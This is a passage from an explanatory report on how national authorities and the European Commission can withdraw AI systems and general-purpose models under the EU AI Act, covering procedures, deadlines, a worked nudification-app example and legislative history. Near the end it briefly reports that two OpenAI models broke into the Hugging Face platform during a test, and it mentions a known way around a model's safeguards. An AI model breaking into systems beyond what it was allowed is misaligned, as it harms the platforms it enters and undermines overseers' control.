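# Powers under the EU AI Act to take AI systems and general-purpose models off the market

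## How national authorities can take an AI system off the market

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It is a product-safety law, like the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Companies must meet certain requirements before they sell a product, and national inspectors can order the product off the market if it falls short. Article 5 bans some uses of AI. "High-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools or the AI in a medical device, carry heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 50 adds lighter transparency duties, such as making sure chatbot users know they are talking to a machine.

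Most of these rules concern AI systems, which are working products or services that use AI, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and many companies can build systems on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the GPT models, which are general-purpose models. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

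The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on the market, supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed this division somewhat. Its text, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities normally still supervise an app that one company builds on an unrelated company's model.

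Article 3 of the Act defines the two strongest measures. A withdrawal (point 17) is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall (point 16) applies to systems that deployers already have and aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. Deployers are those who use AI other than for private purposes. The two measures differ less for an online service than for boxed goods, because a provider that switches off its servers cuts off new and existing users together.

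The Act's parts apply from different dates, some of which the Omnibus changed.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; deadline for states to appoint their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The procedures for taking systems off the market (Articles 79 to 83); transparency duties (Article 50); the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
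| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) |

The original bans therefore bound companies for eighteen months before any authority could use the Act's own withdrawal procedure against a breach.

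### From suspicion to an EU-wide ban

Article 79 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* reproduces it in full. It starts when a national authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that an AI system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The reason may come from the authority's own monitoring or from a complaint, which any person or organisation can file, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. The Act takes its meaning of "risk" from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products. A product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given its purpose and its normal or foreseeable use, so an authority can act before anyone has been harmed.

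The authority must then evaluate the system against all the Act's duties, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. Where it sees a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform and work with the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, so the slowest part of a hard case may well come before any of the deadlines described below begin.

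If the authority finds a breach, it must without undue delay order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law prescribes a shorter period. The order can go to a provider, importer, distributor or deployer. The recipient must fix every copy it has made available anywhere in the EU, even if only one country's regulator has acted.

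If a company fails to take adequate action in time, Article 79 requires the authority to take a provisional measure but lets it choose whether to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states. In the notice, it must identify the system and its supply chain, describe the breach and the risk, and set out the company's arguments. It must also state whether the breach concerns a ban in Article 5, the requirements for high-risk systems, the transparency duties in Article 50, or a defect in the technical standards that the company followed.

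The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach concerns a practice banned by Article 5. (The European Commission's *Article 79*, a summary on its help desk for the Act, gives the 30-day limit for "serious non-compliance", but the binding text confines it to breaches of Article 5.) If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system on their own markets without undue delay.

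Under Article 81, if another state's authority objects to a national measure, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority that took it and the company, then decides whether it is justified. The Commission has six months from the original notice, or 60 days for a banned practice, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it only half that time. If it upholds the measure, all member states must take the system off their markets or restrict it in some comparable way. Otherwise, the state that acted must lift the measure. Neither Article 79 nor Article 81 suspends the national ban while the Commission decides.

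### Wrong labels, lawful dangers and missing paperwork

Articles 80, 82 and 83 adapt the procedure to particular problems with high-risk systems.

Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider's classification of a system as not high-risk. The Act allows this classification for a system in a listed high-risk field if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. An authority that doubts the classification evaluates it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the full set of duties by a date it chooses, without the limit of 15 working days. A provider that misses the date faces a fine, and the authority then takes provisional measures and issues notices as under Article 79. A provider that deliberately misclassified a system to escape the duties also faces a fine.

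Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The national authority can order the company to remove the risk, and must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then reviews every such measure, even if no one has objected, and has no fixed deadline. The Act has no equivalent provision for systems that are not high-risk. A companion chatbot that complied with Article 50 but still harmed its users would pass an Article 79 evaluation, and a regulator would have to use other law, such as the EU's General Product Safety Regulation.

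Article 83 covers breaches of formal requirements: a missing or wrongly used CE mark (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules), a missing or faulty declaration of conformity, no entry in the EU database of high-risk systems, no authorised representative in the EU where the Act requires one, or no technical documentation. The authority first orders the provider to correct the breach. If the breach persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled, without having to show that anyone is in danger.

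### Serious risk and the right to be heard

Regulation 2019/1020 applies to AI systems alongside the Act and provides many of the practical enforcement powers. It lets inspectors demand documents, enter business premises, obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. The Act also lets them see the source code of high-risk systems, but only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

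The regulation also has stricter rules for a "serious risk", meaning that the likelihood and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. The authority must then prohibit the product, or ensure its withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove the risk, and must notify the Commission at once. It may not infer a serious risk just because safer products exist. If no other effective means remains, it can order the removal of content from a website or app store and, if the operator ignores that order, require internet companies to block access. This blocking power may matter more than any order to the provider when a website is anonymous and has no office in Europe.

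Article 18 of the regulation also protects companies. An authority must give exact reasons for any measure and tell the company how and by when it can appeal. Before deciding, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a small company sells an app that turns ordinary portraits into nude pictures. Because the app's image model comes from an unrelated firm, the case falls to a national authority.

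The new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to make such material, or if the system makes it foreseeably and repeatably, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. An app that openly offers to undress strangers breaks the ban because of its purpose. For a general image editor, the answer would depend on its filters. How good those must be is still unsettled, as the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company that strips the safeguards out of an open model cannot shift responsibility to the original developer.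 Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the modified version counts as a new system for which the modifier is liable.

The count below is in calendar days. It applies if day 0 is a Monday, no public holidays fall within the period, the evaluation takes two weeks, and other governments receive the notice on the day the authority sends it.

| Day | Step | Legal time limit |
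|---|---|---|
| 0 | After a complaint, the authority tests the app and opens an evaluation | None |
| 14 | It finds a breach and sends the company a draft order | None |
| 28 | The company's time to comment ends | At least 10 working days |
| 29 | The authority orders the company to remove the function or withdraw the app | Without undue delay |
| 50 | The deadline passes and the company has done nothing | At most 15 working days |
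| 51 | The authority bans the app on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other states | Without undue delay |
| 81 | Nobody has objected; the other states must now restrict the app too | 30 days from the notice |
| 111 | If somebody did object, the Commission must have ruled by now | 60 days from the notice |

Of the 51 days before the national ban, 35 go to the hearing and the company's time to comply. The company also has a right to be heard on the provisional measure, so a careful authority would announce that measure in its order and take comments before the compliance deadline. If the authority treats the case as urgent, skips the prior hearing and gives the company two working days to comply, the national ban can come on day 17 and the EU-wide restriction on day 47. If the breach had concerned only the transparency duties in Article 50, longer time limits would apply,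 and the last two rows would fall at about day 142 and day 234.

The company can also be fined. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Since the order applies to only one system, the firm that supplied the model can keep selling it, and other apps can keep using it. The Commission is responsible for any action against the model.

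### What the authorities can withdraw today

In December 2026 the grounds for withdrawal under the Act are still narrow. Authorities can act against practices banned by Article 5 and breaches of Article 50. Besides the new ban, Article 5 covers social scoring, harmful manipulation, the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work or in schools. Under Article 50, providers of generators that were already on the market before August 2026 have had to mark their output as artificial since 2 December, when their grace period ended.

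Authorities cannot yet take a system off the market for breaching the high-risk duties, which make up most of the Act. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool that systematically ranks women below men will have no duty under the Act to test the data for bias until 2 December 2027. An Article 79 evaluation today would therefore probably find no breach, and a regulator would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. Articles 80, 82 and 83 cannot be used yet either, because they depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems are among those the Omnibus postponed.

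Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's tool from 2026 has no such deadline, and could in principle stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

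### Which states have appointed an authority

The procedure begins with a national authority, so it cannot start in a member state that has not appointed one. Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against those that did not. In the latest official count, in March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the offices that represent each country's authorities to the public and to other governments. The European Commission listed Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, with the decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaiting final adoption.

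Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that nine states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority (the body that approves outside product testers). In another 12 the position was partly clear, and six had appointed neither. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that all the states sent the Commission their lists. The most likely explanation is that CMS's total includes the many existing regulators of machinery, medical devices, banks and so on, which remain responsible for their own sectors under the Act. A state can have dozens of these regulators and still lack a lead authority for a nudification app, which belongs to no traditional sector.

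Some governments have acted since the official count. Germany's entry on the Commission's list was blank, but its telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has been the supervisor since the summer, with more than 40 new posts, Köver reports. Ireland opened a national AI office at about the same time. Denmark had still not named a supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), and Austria had none on 2 December, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026).

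On the first day of the new ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to be down. The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator did the research together. In Indicator's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. It is too early to count this as a failure of Article 79, since even the urgent route in the example takes more than two weeks. The sites' safeguards may also be hard to judge. Grüne maintained that none of the tested sites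 had effective ones, while Mantzarlis reported that outsiders could not verify them. An authority would have to settle whether the safeguards work before it could order anything against a site that claims to serve only consenting adults.

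## How the European Commission can have an AI model withdrawn

Only the Commission can act against the model an AI system is built on, because Article 88 gives it exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office does most of this work on its behalf.

In general, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also test those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Article 55).

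### From talks to a fine

The AI Office begins with informal talks. The European Commission's help desk page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. The Commission may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is usually a request for information. It can cover the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send one.

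If a provider's answers to a request for information are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the board of member state representatives. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows it to evaluate a model without first requesting information, to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on evaluations and allows very wide access, which can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports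 that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft published in March 2026. It called employee-level access an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and complained that providers could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final text keeps employee-level access and has no special procedure for contesting it, though it requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

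The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can pick them from the scientific panel, through an open call or under the EU's procurement rules. It must consider their ties to AI providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The model's provider can object to an expert it thinks is not independent.

After an evaluation, the Commission can request measures under Article 93, including withdrawal. A fine under *Article 101* (European Commission) backs all these powers. If the provider acted intentionally or negligently, the fine can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a breach of the Act's duties, a bad answer to a request for information, a refusal of access and a failure to carry out a requested measure. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much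 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph also reports a 1% ceiling for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not contain one.

The Act fixes only part of the order in which the Commission can use these powers, although Christoph describes them as designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission must carry out an evaluation before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it can impose a fine for breaching Article 55 without first requesting measures. Under the Implementing Regulation, it can also request measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine.

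### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, a more formal version of the technical talks, before it requests information, access or measures. An invitation to this dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, though the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

In the dialogue that precedes a request for measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, such as stronger filters to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The Commission can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph points out that this closely resembles EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law. Because the commitments must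 address a systemic risk, the wording doesn't cover a dispute about copyright or missing documentation.

If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. It is less clear whether the Commission can also fine the provider for the breach, because Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" and the provider offered its commitments voluntarily. For AI systems supervised by the AI Office, the Digital Omnibus expressly makes breaking a commitment punishable.

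### What Article 93 requires before a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None stated |
| (b) | Measures to reduce risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide systemic risk |
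| (c) | Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it | None stated |

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to request that it comply, and can use point (b) only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. The Commission could still demand information under Article 91 or fine the provider. If point (c) has no unstated conditions, the Commission could also request that the provider withdraw the model, which is a far harsher measure than a request to comply.

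Lawyers and scholars describe point (c) in different ways. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a survey of forty AI governance instruments, treats it as a separate power and as the only binding stop provision that applies to general-purpose models. Christoph presents withdrawal as a measure for "the most extreme case", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini presents it as one for "serious cases", though Article 93 contains neither phrase.

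The wording favours Perez. Point (b) spells out its conditions and point (c) has none, which suggests that the legislators left them out on purpose. Point (c) also refers just to "the model", so on its face it covers every general-purpose model, not only those with systemic risk.

The best argument for a narrower reading comes from recital 164 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under the recital, compliance with the provider's obligations "should be enforceable" through requests for measures, including withdrawal and recall. On this reading, withdrawal is a means of enforcing duties, so the Commission would first need to identify a breach. But the recital lists withdrawal alongside the milder requests and does not require the Commission to try those first. And while a recital can help interpret an article, it cannot add a condition the article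 lacks.

No court has ruled on whether the Commission must make a request under (a) or (b) before it can request a withdrawal. The most defensible reading is that it need not, but must show why no milder measure would work, since the measure has to be "necessary". For example, it could hardly justify withdrawing a model over a missing training-data summary if it had never asked for the summary.

### Whether the Commission can impose the ban itself

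The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request to withdraw a model. But Article 93 does not let the Commission carry out the withdrawal itself, so the model stays on the market if the provider still refuses. National authorities, by contrast, must ban or restrict an AI system themselves when a company ignores their order.

The Commission also has no clear power to charge a penalty for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in a sentence about calculating amounts, but it grants only the power to impose fines. A rich provider could therefore pay the fine and keep selling the model, at least until the Commission brought a second case over the continued refusal.

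Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation seems to close this gap. It lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only before it opens proceedings for a fine, and only if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

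This would be a real ban, but its legal basis is doubtful. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, nor does Article 93. An implementing act can fill in the details of a law but cannot create an important new power. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the legislators wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures into the law itself. A provider that received such an order under the AI Act would therefore have a good argument that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Even if the order were valid, Article 101 does not list ignoring it as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement instead.

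A provider may also withdraw a model of its own accord. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Perez explains that under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

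### What withdrawal would mean for a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, so neither term has a settled meaning for models. By analogy with systems, a withdrawal would stop new supply of a model, and a recall would also reach customers who already have it. The Act's definition of "making available on the market" does cover models, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated text shows. It is therefore reasonably clear that a request to restrict a model's availability means the provider must limit or stop supplying it in the EU.

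As with online systems, the distinction matters little when customers use a model on the provider's own servers. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the safeguards. Article 93 does not specify when a withdrawn model may return or what the provider must prove first.

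A recall would achieve much less against a model whose weights anyone can download. The provider could delete its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Article 93 requests go only to providers, and among the forty instruments, Perez found none addressed to the online hubs where people download models.

Perez also reads the power as covering only a model's availability on the market. On that reading, it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to stop a company from running a model internally, for example for its own AI research.

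### The right to reply and court review

The Implementing Regulation gives detailed rights to a provider that faces a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply (the March draft allowed 14). The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file unredacted, but not the Commission's internal documents.

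These rights do not apply to a request for withdrawal, because Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations and proceedings for fines. A few of its general provisions may still matter, such as Article 13, which requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a deadline under the AI Act. The main protection comes from Article 94 of the Act, which gives model providers the same Article 18 rights that companies have against national authorities, including at least 10 working days to respond in non-urgent cases. A provider could therefore have as little as two weeks to argue against withdrawal, compared with at least three weeks to argue against a fine.

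The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The Act has no similar rule for requests under Article 93. To challenge one, a provider would have to bring an ordinary action for annulment under the EU treaties, in which the court can strike down an unlawful decision but cannot replace it with its own. The provider would first have to show that a "request" has binding legal effects, and the threat of a fine is a strong argument that it does. The action would not automatically suspend the request, so the provider would have to ask the court separately for a suspension. For a model on sale, the ruling on suspension could matter more than the final judgment.

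### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The Commission cannot fault them for a breach before then, so if withdrawal requires a breach, it cannot yet have these older models withdrawn. If point (c) stands alone, the Commission could try to act against an older model because of the risk it poses, though the provider would surely argue that the grace period protects it. This dispute has little bearing on the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 and has no grace period.

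### Chatbots and platforms under the AI Office

The AI Office has a stronger power over the AI systems in its sole charge than the Commission has over models. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 75 to give the Office sole charge of systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

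The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus lists exceptions to the rule for systems built on a provider's own model. National authorities still supervise systems related to products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. Companies that only use a chatbot from an unrelated provider remain under national supervision too.

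The AI Office can directly order the withdrawal of AI systems in its charge. Article 75a gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority under the Act's enforcement section, together with powers from Regulation 2019/1020. These powers include ordering corrective action and, if the company does not act, prohibiting the system or ordering its withdrawal or recall. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can use the corrective measures in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, and refers to decisions "to withdraw or recall the AI system from the market". The AI Office must notify the national authority of each market concerned before making such a decision, but these authorities cannot veto it.

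Besides fines, the AI Office can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day that an operator ignores a corrective order. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments on any of the Act's duties for these systems. The Court of Justice can review the AI Office's fines and periodic payments in full.

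As a result, the AI Office could order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, but the Commission could only request the withdrawal of the underlying model, unless the courts uphold its power to order interim measures. An order against ChatGPT would not stop OpenAI from selling access to the model to other companies. The AI Office would also need grounds that apply to systems, which in December 2026 are still mainly the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. If the concern was that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and ChatGPT met those rules, the AI Office would have to use the weaker powers over models.

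## What governments, industry and civil society have argued for

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave national authorities the power to withdraw AI systems from the market, using a procedure borrowed from EU product-safety law. It contained no rules for general-purpose models. Those were added in negotiations between the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament. Negotiators wrote the rules for enforcing them, including the Commission's power over models, only at the end of 2023, after a dispute over whether the Act should bind model developers at all.

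### Who added the 15-day limit

The 2021 proposal already had the main steps of today's Article 79, but it gave companies a "reasonable period" to comply instead of a fixed limit. The governments' position of December 2022 let each authority choose the period. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a limit of 15 working days in Amendment 598, which EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, shows beside the proposal's wording. The final Article 79 keeps Parliament's figure.

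| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's time to comply | "Reasonable period" | Authority decides | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Time for objections | 3 months | 3 months, or 30 days for banned practices | Same as Council | Same as Council |
| Commission's ruling, counted from the notice | 9 months | 9 months, or 60 days for banned practices | 3 months, or 60 days for banned practices | 6 months, or 60 days for banned practices |
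| Systems that comply but are dangerous | All AI systems | High-risk and general-purpose systems | All AI systems, if the risk is serious | High-risk systems |
| Complaints | No specific right | Any person or organisation | Individuals and groups, who can sue if they get no answer | Any person or organisation |

The governments first proposed the fast track for banned practices, and Parliament copied it. Parliament wanted the Commission to rule within three months. That would have been hard to apply, because other states had the same three months to object, and an objection on the last day would have left the Commission no time. The final text allows six months, halfway between Parliament's three and the governments' nine.

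The drafts also show why no authority can use the Act against a companion chatbot that follows the rules but harms its users. The Commission's proposal would have let authorities order the withdrawal of any dangerous AI system, even one that complied with the Act. Member state governments narrowed this to high-risk and general-purpose systems. Parliament kept it for all systems, but only where they posed a "serious risk" and the company had first failed to remove that risk. In the final Act, the power over compliant systems covers only high-risk ones.

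Parliament also wanted authorities to be able to open a case over harm to the environment, democracy or the rule of law, but "risk" in the final Act covers only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. At Parliament's request, the lack of a registration, technical documentation or an EU representative each became grounds for withdrawal.

### How models came under the Act

EU governments were the first to write rules for general-purpose AI. In May 2022 they discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose systems as those designed for tasks such as image and speech recognition, including open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Much of what the Act now calls a model could have fallen under that definition. By December 2022, a year before the final deal, the governments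 wanted national authorities to be able to order a general-purpose system off the market, even if it met every requirement.

In 2023, Parliament instead targeted "foundation models", its name for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It proposed giving their providers separate duties and making them liable to fines. National authorities could jointly investigate suspected breaches that were widespread or likely to affect at least 45 million people, and a new AI Office would coordinate the investigations. Powers of investigation stayed with national authorities, and Parliament's articles on withdrawal mentioned only AI systems, so it did not ask for a central power to withdraw models.

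In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt foundation models from the Act's binding rules. Their joint paper argued that the Act should regulate applications, because the danger lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. Model developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models can do and where they fail. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce them later if developers broke the codes. Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral AI, also argued that month for regulating applications. If the law held application makers responsible for safety, he said, they would demand safer models, and developers would compete to supply them.

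The paper did not mention withdrawal, but its approach would have left no obligations to enforce that way. The approach is weak because a small company building an app has little influence over a large model developer and often cannot inspect the model.

Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, proposed a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) kept codes as the main way for developers to show compliance, but backed them with binding duties. It presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the final Act lowered this threshold to 10²⁵. Spain argued that rules for models needed a "new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", with an AI Office inside the Commission. National authorities would remain responsible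 for AI systems, where Spain thought market surveillance was working well.

The Spanish presidency's note set out a separate chapter on enforcing the rules for models, which none of the three institutions' opening positions had. Negotiators reached a political deal on 9 December 2023, and the compromise text that circulated in January 2024 let the Commission request a model's withdrawal. The power therefore first appeared between June 2023 and January 2024, most probably in the Spanish chapter. It received very little public debate, which may help explain why Article 93 gives so little detail about when the Commission can use it.

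### The fight over the AI Office, 2025–2026

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying model, but did not specify that those powers were exclusive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in the Digital Omnibus, to give the AI Office exclusive powers over these systems and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In practice, the AI Office would decide whether to ban ChatGPT, instead of national authorities.

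The governments accepted the principle but argued about its limits. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), a compromise text of 12 February, left national authorities to supervise AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products such as medical devices. The final law has further exceptions for fields such as policing and the courts, where governments have long protected their own supervisory powers.

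The Commission had wanted to specify the AI Office's powers later, in an implementing act. In the February text, the governments also called for provisions in the law itself on how those powers are used, covering judicial authorisation and fundamental rights, with only further details left to an implementing act. The Commission created the interim bans on models in an implementing regulation, and a model provider could similarly argue that they belong in the law itself.

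The governments' text made the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for large platforms. The AI Office could still investigate and act against breaches afterwards. Information gathered under one law could be used in a case under the other only if the company agreed, which would considerably protect platforms investigated under both.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and sent the file back to its committees for negotiations with the governments. The Omnibus entered into force in July. By then, all the institutions accepted that somebody should have the power to withdraw these systems, but they disagreed about who should hold it.

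### The case for a strong central power

Supporters of central enforcement point out that a large model reaches all 27 EU countries at once. If each country judged it separately, the result could depend on which regulator had the staff to look, and in March 2026 most states had not even given the Commission a contact point. A single office can build up expertise and make one decision for the whole market.

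In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He was criticising the Office's passivity in general, and the article does not report him asking for a model to be withdrawn.

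AI safety organisations have mostly argued about who should bear the duties. The Future of Life Institute campaigned from 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, arguing that the developer can fix a flaw in the model once, while the many smaller firms that build on the model often cannot fix it. The same reasoning supports a power to withdraw the model, since withdrawing one app leaves the flaw in every other app built on the model.

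Safety groups also distrust voluntary promises. In November 2026 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call, a declaration hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign it. CeSIA's criticism of the declaration does not show what the group thinks of Article 93.

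### Complaints, remedies and independent regulators

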